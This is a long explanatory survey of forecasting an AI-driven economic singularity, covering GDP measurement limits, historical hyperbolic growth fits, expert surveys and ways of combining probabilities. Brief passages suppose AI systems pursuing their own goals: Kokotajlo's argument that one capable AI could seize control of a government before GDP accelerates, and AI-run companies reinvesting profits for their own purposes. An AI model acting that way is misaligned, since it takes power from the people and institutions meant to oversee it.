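Trammell takes this to an extreme with a model in which every product has its own singularity, a date when it becomes free and unlimited. Products invented later have later dates. A product's contribution to GDP growth is its share of spending times its growth rate. Half a year before its singularity, a product grows at about 290 percent a year. With a hundredth of a year to go, it grows at about 2,170 percent, but its share is only about an eighth as large. The two changes cancel exactly, and GDP grows at the same rate forever. That rate is 400 percent a year, but only because of the units he chose. He compares the products to books. Anyone can have unlimited free copies of the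 *Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books.

*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) reaches a related result for ordinary growth. If a constant number of new goods appears each year, and their prices and quantities follow a typical product life cycle, official real GDP can keep growing at a positive rate without exponential growth in quantity, quality or variety. Steady real GDP growth of 2 percent a year therefore doesn't prove that any of these has grown at that rate.

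These models only show what can happen. Measured growth slows only if output of new products grows more slowly than output of old ones, and semiconductor output grew faster. Trammell gives two reasons why slower growth in new products might be common. Researchers have to divide their time among more products, and producers learn by making a product, but they make little of it while it is new and expensive. Either effect could be weak in an economy with a vast number of AI researchers.

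Trammell's central case for a fully automated economy is a peak growth rate one million to ten million times today's, and the middle half of his outcomes runs from ten times to a trillion times. He starts from robots that build robots. Some octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, and he thinks machines could eventually do at least as well. He also sees a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, holds GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. Overall, he gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate. In some of the slow-growth cases, output of everything people make today explodes but new products hide this in the GDP figures, so those odds overstate the chance that AI has only moderate effects.

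### Can GDP show how far AI has come?

Some AI researchers have used GDP to date AI progress. One popular definition calls the arrival of advanced AI slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) objects that this measures the wrong thing. He wants to know when people will reach the "point of no return", where they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks this will probably happen before GDP accelerates.

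He argues that both events result from advances in AI, but depend on different abilities and come after different delays. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers in a great many jobs, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. But one very capable system might be enough to gain control of a government, even if it costs a million dollars a day. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market. He cites the European empires as a precedent, because they controlled the oceans and much of the Americas by 1700, well before growth in world output accelerated around 1850.

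Paul Christiano, whose definition Kokotajlo was criticising, still expected growth to accelerate first. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies can put each generation to use before a substantially better one exists. Christiano also disputed the historical precedent, as did a reader in the forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. The reader thought growth was already speeding up by 1700 and preferred country-level data to world output. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better guide, since they will probably accelerate first, but thought most of his argument still held.

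Matthew Barnett supported Kokotajlo with evidence from economic history. Technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation and may have lowered output before they raised it. Regulation could delay the gains further. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes the view that governments will keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine unless it is powerful enough to upend politics.

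The case for a delay is strong, but the case that the point of no return comes first is more speculative, because it depends on how AI might take power and how quickly. The delay alone is enough reason to forecast the dates of AI progress and GDP acceleration separately. GDP is the right measure for a finance ministry, which needs to know when output and tax receipts will accelerate, but a regulator who waits for GDP to accelerate may be years late. Dating AI progress requires measures of what AI can do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate instead of GDP.

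### Output that people don't consume

GDP includes investment as well as consumption, so it can rise rapidly while people consume no more than before. Suppose output is 100 today, of which people consume 80 and invest 20. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth, output is 1,379. If 95 percent of that goes to machines that build more machines, people consume 69, less than the 80 they consume today.

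A milder version of this problem already affects comparisons between countries. The economists Jones and Klenow, quoted by the American Economic Association, point out that long working hours and high investment both raise GDP per head, but GDP doesn't reflect the leisure and consumption people give up.

In standard growth models, the gap eventually closes because people invest only to consume more later. It might not close if whoever controls the machines wants something else. A government in an arms race could put most of the extra output into weapons, which GDP would count just as it counts food. AI systems that ran companies for their own purposes could reinvest the profits indefinitely. Growiec distinguishes the future of humanity from the future of human civilization, and an economy of machines could in principle outlast its people, which would make GDP per head meaningless.

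Forecasters should therefore project consumption and investment separately. They need to do so anyway to apply the Ramsey rule.

### What to report beside GDP

Four other measures help to show what kind of growth a forecast contains.

| Measure | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | How much of the output reaches people | Free services, work at home, and how unequally people share the total |
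| Energy use | The physical scale of the economy, without any prices | Efficiency, and whether the energy does anything useful |
| Computing capacity | How much work AI could do, often before it affects GDP | Better software, idle chips, and what the computers are for |
| Life expectancy | Gains in health, whatever they cost | Income, leisure, and illness that doesn't kill |

Consumption per person is the most important of these for judging living standards, but it has the same problems with price weights and new products as GDP. Energy and computing capacity don't have those problems, and they are also useful for checking a forecast. If energy use per unit of output fell by 5 percent a year, ten years of 30 percent annual growth would still require about eight times as much energy as today. A forecaster who doesn't expect energy supply to grow that much has to assume a much faster fall in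 energy use per unit of output, or lower the growth rate.

Life expectancy rises quickly if medicine improves, because statisticians calculate it from current death rates. It also falls in a catastrophe that might leave output per survivor almost unchanged.

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to measure living standards with a single number that includes new and free goods. They use the value of a statistical life, which is calculated from how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. People who expect a better life should pay more to keep it. By this measure, the well-being an American can expect over a lifetime may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional calculations from consumption suggest it roughly doubled. But the result depends heavily on the interest rate. If the correct rate were 4 percentage points above the rate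 on short-term government debt, well-being would instead have fallen by more than half. Very fast growth may also change interest rates a great deal, so the measure would be least reliable during the acceleration a forecaster wants to assess.

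## Dating a singularity from historical growth data

A forecaster can also estimate the date of a singularity without modelling AI. World population and output have tended to grow faster as they got larger, so one can fit an accelerating curve to centuries of data, extend it, and find the year in which it becomes infinite. The method's main attraction is that it needs no assumptions about tasks, chips or research. Published fits have given dates from 2004 to 2175, and the best-known date has just passed.

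### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They assumed that people who can communicate help one another survive, so a larger population grows at a faster rate. That assumption leads to the curve

population = K / (years left)^k

where "years left" counts down to the date at which population becomes infinite. They chose K, k and the date to make the squared errors as small as possible. The best fit had a K of 179 billion, a k of 0.99 and a date late in 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was only about 7 percent. With k so close to 1, each doubling of the population takes about half of the time that remains.

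They named Friday 13 November 2026 as doomsday, apparently as a joke. About eight billion people were alive when the date passed. The table compares their curve with later population estimates.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.6% |
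| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2019 | 23.2 billion | 7.6 billion | 12.6% | 1.1% |

Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. But because growth had exceeded the curve's rate in the 1960s, the population stayed close to the curve for another 25 years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* describes it as still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Growth rates are therefore a better test of such a curve than levels, which can look right long after the equation has failed.

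Von Foerster and colleagues were reassured that earlier rulers could have made much the same prediction. Using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the date calculated in 1960, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. This shows only that successive fits agreed. Much of the improvement also came from being closer to the date, since the error was about a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and a seventh for Napoleon. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for a model of AI research in which discoveries arrive at random. Even if the forecaster knows every parameter, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same fraction of that time, however near the explosion is.

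### A mechanism, and more data

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) describes an economic explanation for the curve that the economist Michael Kremer gave in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and in a poor society extra output keeps more people alive. Kremer took population estimates going back to 1 million BC and related the growth rate from each estimate to the next to the population at the start of that interval. For the data up to 1960, the exponent e in the first section's growth equation was 1.22. Population was growing at about 1.85 percent a year in the mid-1950s, so the formula for the time remaining would put the singularity around 2000.

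This mechanism doesn't have to produce an infinity. The demographer Ronald Lee had published a similar model in 1988, with a different formula for how people and technology affect each other. In Lee's version, growth can keep speeding up, but population is finite on every date. Whether historical data imply a singularity date therefore depends partly on the choice of formula.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, looked for a singularity in world output and stock market indices as well as population. A simple accelerating curve put the singularity at 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P. To account for the ups and downs around the curve, they then added waves that get shorter as the date approaches, and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years. For population, this moved the date by 26 years, more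 than twice the stated margin of error. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that a direct fit finds many curves that match the data almost equally well.

They interpreted the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime and didn't expect anything to become infinite. Because population growth had peaked around 1970, they thought the change might already have begun.

### Roodman's random histories

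The most careful attempt is Roodman's. He used world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, because he considers output a better indicator than population of how much a society can innovate. In 1990 dollars, output rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion. His equation is, in simplified form,

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is output, and B corresponds to the exponent e. The constant δ (delta) allows for a slow loss of productive capacity, such as when knowledge dies out. The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. A shock affects all later output. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Earlier fits left this out because they used a smooth curve and treated each data point's distance from it as a separate error.

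The fitting works as follows.

- Choose trial values for s, B, δ and the typical size of the shocks.
- For each data point, calculate how probable the next one is under those values. A gap of 500 years leaves room for more shocks than a gap of ten, so the range of likely outcomes is wider.
- Multiply the probabilities together, and search for the values that make the whole series most probable.
- Start from output in 2019 and calculate the probability that it becomes infinite by each later date.

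The best-fitting B is 0.55, and the median date for the singularity is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, gives a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but under the fitted equation the probability of avoiding it forever is about 1 in 10^69. That figure leaves out the possibility that the equation no longer holds. A colleague's post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, restates the result using a more useful threshold, with an even chance that growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2043.

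Roodman also fitted the equation to other data.

| Data | Exponent B | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| World output from 1 million BC, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
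| Brad De Long's output estimates, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| French output per person | 0.95 | 2065 |

The first two rows cover the same history, but using every year after 1950 instead of every tenth delays the estimated singularity by 26 years. The fifth row is more troubling, because the singularity was 31 years away with data up to 2000 and still 28 years away with data up to 2019.

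Roodman tested the equation by fitting it only to the data before each point and comparing the prediction with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was faster than the equation can easily explain. Since 1990, output has been well below the middle of the predictions. The fitted equation implies growth of about 7 percent a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged 3.6 percent over the preceding nine years. If 2047 were the right date for the singularity, growth in 2026 would have to be nearly 9 percent, far above the world economy's current rate.

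### Jumps instead of a smooth curve

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson explains the same acceleration without growth ever becoming infinite. He treats history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps in the growth rate. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial economy is moving towards doubling every 6.3 years. Growth in each new period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

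This model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best smooth hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Part of the improvement comes from having eight adjustable parameters instead of three. But a better fit would also be expected if farming and industry were real breaks in the growth trend, as Roodman's results for 1820 to 1913 suggest.

If the next jump resembles the last ones, output will double every one to two weeks after it. At one doubling every two weeks, the economy would grow 67-million-fold in a year. Because this growth rate is constant, output would never become infinite, although the distinction would matter little in practice.

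Hanson's dates are as uncertain as the others. If the industrial period had lasted for as many doublings as the earlier ones, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996. A simpler version of the model gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which past period one copies. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives only "within a century or so". *Is a singularity just around the corner* (Hanson 1998) instead used trends in saving and investment since 1750, and put the shift to fast growth about a century and a half away.

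The industrial part of the model hasn't predicted growth well since. Hanson expected the doubling time of world output to shorten from about 15 years towards six, but on Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double after 2000.

### A fit with three data points

Readers can reproduce the main problem with a calculator. As in the first section, if output grows hyperbolically, one divided by its growth rate falls steadily and reaches zero at the singularity. Readers can calculate two growth rates from three output figures, and those two rates are enough to find the singularity's date.

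Roodman's series puts world output at $741 billion in 1820, $2,767 billion in 1913 and $8,407 billion in 1960. Growth averaged 1.42 percent a year over the first interval and 2.36 percent over the second. The reciprocals of these rates are 71 and 42. If we assign each reciprocal to the middle of its interval, the value fell by 28 in the 70 years from 1866 to 1936, or 0.40 a year. At that pace it would reach zero after another 105 years, in 2041.

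Output in 2019 was $73,640 billion. Growth since 1960 averaged 3.68 percent, and one divided by that is 27. The best straight line through all three values reaches zero in 2062, so adding this one data point moves the date by 21 years. The next table uses only three points at a time.

| Data points | One divided by growth, first interval | Second interval | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
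| 1700, 1820, 1913 | 192 | 71 | 1928 |
| 1820, 1913, 1960 | 71 | 42 | 2041 |
| 1913, 1960, 2019 | 42 | 27 | 2085 |
| 1950, 1973, 2019 | 21 | 30 | None |

(The midpoints are an approximation. Solving for the exact curve through each set of points gives 1941, 2039 and 2091 for the first three rows.)

In the last row growth slows down, so the line slopes the wrong way to produce a singularity. World output grew by about 5 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, 3.1 percent from 1973 to 2000, and 3.7 percent from 2000 to 2019. The recovery after 2000 is partly due to China and other poor countries catching up with rich ones, which will stop adding to growth once they have caught up. The third row still shows acceleration only because its first interval includes two world wars and the Great Depression.

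### How much of the data is guesswork

Of the 36 output figures in Roodman's preferred series, 21 are for years before 1500, when nobody measured output. For 10,000 BC, he multiplies an estimated four million people by $400 each, a rough figure for bare subsistence. He assumes that income per person rose and fell with population between the few early dates for which the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income. The early output figures therefore mostly reflect population estimates, which are themselves uncertain. One database that Roodman uses to weight the observations gives a margin of error of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

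The estimates can differ even in the direction of change. Between AD 1 and 1000, income per person rises from $404 to $494 under De Long's method but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's estimates.

Errors of this kind have a fairly small effect on the date. When Roodman scaled the oldest figures up or down by a factor of 2.7, with smaller changes for later ones, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The larger problem is that poor data can't show whether growth sped up gradually, as Roodman's equation requires, or in jumps, as Hanson's does. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who is evidently Roodman concedes that with data this bad, complex math may add little to a verbal argument. He also warns that if a model is just a curve plus an unspecified error, every curve fits. Roodman's own method avoids this problem, which is why it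 can fail the tests on 1820 and 1990.

### When output stopped producing people

Kremer's mechanism works only if extra output leads to population growth. This held for most of history, but in the last century or so people in most countries have become richer and had fewer children. Roodman's singularity dates, 2047 for output and 2175 for population, differ partly because of this change.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation for why growth at the technological frontier hasn't risen since about 1880. As ideas get harder to find, growth can keep accelerating only if higher output increases the number of researchers. On this view, economists should expect a long acceleration followed by steady growth, and fitting one curve to both periods is a mistake.

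Roodman doubts that the steady period is so easy to explain. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate. He points out that standard models produce steady growth because economists put a steadily growing input into them. The steady period could be a pause of a century or two in the acceleration of growth. Jones argues that longer schooling and a rising share of people in research made up for slower population growth. That may be right, but the historical curve doesn't include either factor.

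### Could AI repair the link?

The usual defence of the long-run curve is that AI could turn higher output into more researchers, as births no longer do. Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) dates the cancellation of the singularity to that year but suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. Growiec's argument that human thinking limits growth also supports this defence, because an economy that can buy thinking in the form of computers can again turn higher output into more research.

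That is a good reason to take the historical acceleration seriously, but it also means the historical data can't date the singularity. If the feedback broke in the 1960s and AI restores it, the years to a singularity have to be counted from when AI can do most of the research, and that date can't be estimated from population in 1300 or output in 1820. If growth were 3 percent a year when the feedback resumed and Roodman's exponent of 0.55 still held, the singularity would come about 61 years later. That would be 2091 if the feedback resumed in 2030 and 2111 if it resumed in 2050. Even the exponent might change, because people take 20 years to raise a new researcher, while a company can copy an AI in minutes.

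### Large changes without a timetable

The historical record supports a more modest claim that doesn't depend on any fitted curve. These average growth rates of world output come from Roodman's series.

| Period | Growth a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 0.07% | 950 years |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000 to 1820 | 0.2% | 310 years |
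| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1950 to 2019 | 3.8% | 18 years |

Even if the ancient figures are wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate has risen at least a hundredfold since the beginning of farming. A forecaster who treats growth of 2 or 3 percent as permanent has to explain why the rate has stopped changing. But growth also slowed in the first millennium AD and stayed slow for centuries, so past accelerations don't mean that another is due.

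The historical record also doesn't guarantee that the next large change will be upwards. Roodman ran a version of his model in which production uses up natural resources faster than nature replaces them. Output began to explode as before, then collapsed as the resources ran out. He takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible route to another explosion. Forecasters can use this history to justify including a wider range of growth rates, both higher and lower, but the date of a singularity has to come from evidence about AI.

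## Assigning probabilities and combining the scenarios

There has never been a singularity, so forecasters can't estimate its probability from past frequencies. They have to rely on judgement, and then combine paths on which output may differ by a factor of a hundred. The Dallas Fed's chart shows the extreme paths beside the trend without giving a probability for any of them.

### What experts expect

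*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of expert judgement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it covered 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Respondents took eight hours on average. Most results combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group of AI experts.

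Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030.

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Robots load dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than most people.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances, though not revolutionary ones, and driverless taxis can go wherever a human driver can.
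- **Rapid progress:** No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI, and AI agents run companies as well as highly competent chief executives. AI finishes years of research in months or days. Robots do the full range of factory work.

An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as the professionals who do the work and costs no more than their salary.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. They then forecast US growth overall and under each scenario. For 2025 to 2029, the median overall forecast was 2.4 or 2.5 percent a year in every group. The table gives the forecasts for 2045 to 2049.

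| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, overall forecast | Growth if progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Every group's median is far below 30 percent, but forecasts vary within the groups. Under rapid progress, the middle half of the economists' forecasts runs from 3.0 to 4.5 percent, while a quarter of the AI experts expect 10 percent or more. The economists' median of 3.5 percent was 4.0 percent before Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for a sample with too few experienced and North American economists.

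The economists most often explained expecting so little by saying that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought that under rapid progress, social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could hold growth back.

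### Does rapid progress mean a singularity?

The rapid scenario describes what AI can do on one date. It doesn't include better AI speeding up progress, and respondents could assume that law or habit would keep companies from using the AI. So the 14 percent is the economists' probability of very capable AI, and it would be a mistake to use it in a forecast as the probability of a singularity.

Still, machines with these abilities could do nearly all research and production. If companies used them that widely, the sum in the explosion condition from the section on feedback would be about 7.5, and any sum above one is enough for growth to keep accelerating. The economists evidently expect companies to use them much less.

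GDP growth of 3.5 percent is about 3.2 percent per person. A rough calculation using Jones and Tonetti's accounting, with an elasticity of 0.3, implies that machines would then take over about 2.5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7 percent since 1950. At 2.5 percent a year, people would still do more than half of their present tasks in 2050, even though machines had been able to do nearly all of them at no greater cost since 2030. The 3.5 percent forecast therefore depends on a long delay in adoption, which is possible but a strong assumption.

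The survey's growth questions also skip the years from 2030 to 2044. The question for "2030" covers the five years to the *beginning* of 2030, so it ends almost a year before AI reaches the abilities in the scenario. The question for "2050" covers only 2045 to 2049. Someone who expected an explosion in the 2030s, followed by a return to slow growth, could answer both questions with ordinary growth rates.

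Other people also use "singularity" imprecisely. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). GDP is roughly $32 trillion today, so it would have to grow about 8 percent a year, if both figures include inflation. With inflation at 2 percent, real growth would be about 6 percent, far below the threshold for explosive growth. The same article reports that about 80 percent of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026.

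### What the experts disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve but largely agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after fitting a bell curve to each economist's forecasts and dividing the total variance of growth to 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
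| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios, as each economist sees them | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Ninety-eight percent of the disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy. The shares for growth to 2050 are similar.

This result partly reflects how small an effect the economists expect from AI. If rapid progress has a 14 percent chance and adds one percentage point to growth, the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12. That is about 5 percent of the total variance of 2.2, as in the survey. If the economists expected rapid progress to add ten points, the variance between scenarios would be 12, more than all the other variance combined, and disagreement about AI's abilities would matter a great deal.

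The method also limits how much disagreement can appear, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent a year when pooling the forecasts, so a forecast of 50 percent counts the same as one of 10 percent. They acknowledge that two forecasters may have imagined different abilities under the same label.

Doubling the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent, and lowering the probability of slow progress by the same amount, raises the economists' average growth forecast for the late 2040s by only about 0.2 percentage points. The forecast depends far more on how fast the economy would grow if AI did progress rapidly, so forecasters should spend most of their effort estimating that.

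### Judging forecasts of something that has never happened

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and no one has such a record for singularities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that people chosen for accuracy on near-term events may do no better than others on distant and radically new ones.

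Forecasts of AI progress have consistently been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI researchers underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like those that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize was about 2054. An AI-generated solution to one appeared in September 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so the slow scenario's assumption that AI rarely solves difficult problems is already out of date in mathematics.

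But most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. The record therefore supports higher probabilities for capable AI, but it doesn't show that economists have underestimated the effect of capable AI on growth. Flat early growth is only weak evidence about whether they have.

The way people ask for forecasts can also hide extreme views. Karger and colleagues showed a chart of past growth beside the question and suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth. They also asked the expert groups to reconsider growth forecasts below −2 percent or above 30 percent, though people could keep their answers. The whole round of checks changed the medians only slightly.

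Asking forecasters only for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth can miss extreme scenarios. If a forecaster sees a 9 percent chance of extinction, a 9 percent chance of explosive growth and otherwise expects growth near the trend, all three percentiles fall in the ordinary range. It would be better to ask directly for the probability that growth exceeds 30 percent in at least one year before 2050.

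A wager described in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) comes close to this. One side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per head has risen at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a probability of about 20 percent. That is far higher than the probability implied by the economists' percentiles, but it comes from very few people.

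### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Many people use the expected date of AGI as a substitute for the date of a singularity. Current AGI forecasts are more than 20 years apart, partly because they refer to different things.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score such a prediction a year later. He contrasts it with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose median date for a carefully defined event he gives as 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's latest forecasts.

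At the other end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) think that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough at research that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
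| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, in O'Neill and colleagues | First "general AI system" | Median 2032, as of April 2026 |
| LEAP, in Lee | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

These forecasts also change quickly. The Metaculus median was 2062 in 2020, so it has moved 30 years earlier in about six years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months.

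In November, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI's own contribution. A speed-up that large by then had less than a 4 percent chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

After a surprise of that size, a forecaster should allow for the possibility that a model is wrong, though one surprise doesn't prove it. Suppose a growth model gives explosive growth a 1 percent chance. If there is a 20 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, and explosive growth would then have a 25 percent chance, the total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 5.8 percent, of which 5 points come from the case in which the model is wrong.

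### From capable AI to explosive growth

A forecaster who has a date for AGI still needs to estimate how likely AGI is to cause explosive growth. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labour. The economists in the survey give only about a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent in the late 2040s, even under rapid AI progress, so their probability of 30 percent growth in those years must be lower.

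Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that AI able to broadly replace labour will arrive in time to affect growth before 2051. If such AI arrives, the chance that it leads to explosive growth by then might be 5 percent or 50 percent, which makes the overall probability 3 percent or 30 percent. This tenfold difference comes entirely from economic assumptions about the effect of such AI, so later AGI surveys won't remove it.

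A forecaster can divide the second step further, into whether the feedback is strong enough and whether scarce tasks, energy or regulation stop it. This helps expose the assumptions, but each probability has to take the earlier steps as given. If AI has already automated most research, for example, many obstacles have turned out to be weak. Multiplying several cautious estimates as if they were independent can make an outcome look far less likely than it is.

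Forecasters also have to choose how to combine different people's answers. If one expert says 1 percent and another says 30, the simple average is 15.5 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 6 percent, because that method gives more weight to the first expert's confidence. Neither method is always right. Karger and colleagues note research showing that even a simple average of well-calibrated forecasts is no longer well calibrated, so it is safest to publish the individual answers along with the combined one.

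### Yearly and cumulative chances

Some experts think in yearly chances and others in chances by a certain date. Suppose that in any year before a singularity begins, there is a 2 percent chance that it begins that year. Adding up 25 years would give 50 percent, which is too high because it keeps counting new starts in worlds where the singularity has already begun. The chance of getting through one year without it is 98 percent, and the chance of getting through 25 is 0.98^25, or 60 percent. The cumulative chance is the remaining 40 percent:

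cumulative chance = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years

The formula can also convert a cumulative probability into an annual one. A 10 percent chance over 25 years corresponds to about 0.4 percent a year. The 20 percent chance implied by the GDP wager, spread over the seven years from 2027 to 2033, corresponds to about 3 percent a year.

The yearly chance can vary over time. If it is 1 percent for five years, 4 percent for the next ten and 2 percent for the ten after that, the chance of no singularity over the 25 years is 0.99^5 × 0.96^10 × 0.98^10, or 52 percent, so the cumulative chance of one is 48 percent.

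Uncertainty about the yearly chance also affects the cumulative chance. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 4 percent, so that it averages 2 percent. The cumulative chance over 25 years is then half of zero plus half of 64 percent, or 32 percent, compared with 40 percent if the yearly chance were known to be 2 percent. A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance should therefore calculate the cumulative chance for each possible value and then average the results.

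### Combining a slow path with a fast one

Suppose that over the next 25 years, output has a 90 percent chance of growing 2 percent a year and a 10 percent chance of growing 20 percent a year. Output ends at 1.64 times today's level on the slow path and 95 times on the fast one. A forecaster could average the two paths in at least three plausible ways.

| Method | Output after 25 years | Equivalent growth |
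|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.6 times today's | 2% a year |
| Average the growth rates, then compound | 2.5 times | 3.8% |
| Average the levels of output | 11 times | 10% |

Mean output is 11 times its present level, since 0.9 × 1.64 + 0.1 × 95.4 = 11.0. But output is never close to that level on either path in this example, and a government that planned for 10 percent growth would be badly wrong on both. Averaging the growth rates gives the wrong mean output, because most of the mean comes from the less likely path, where growth compounds at the high rate.

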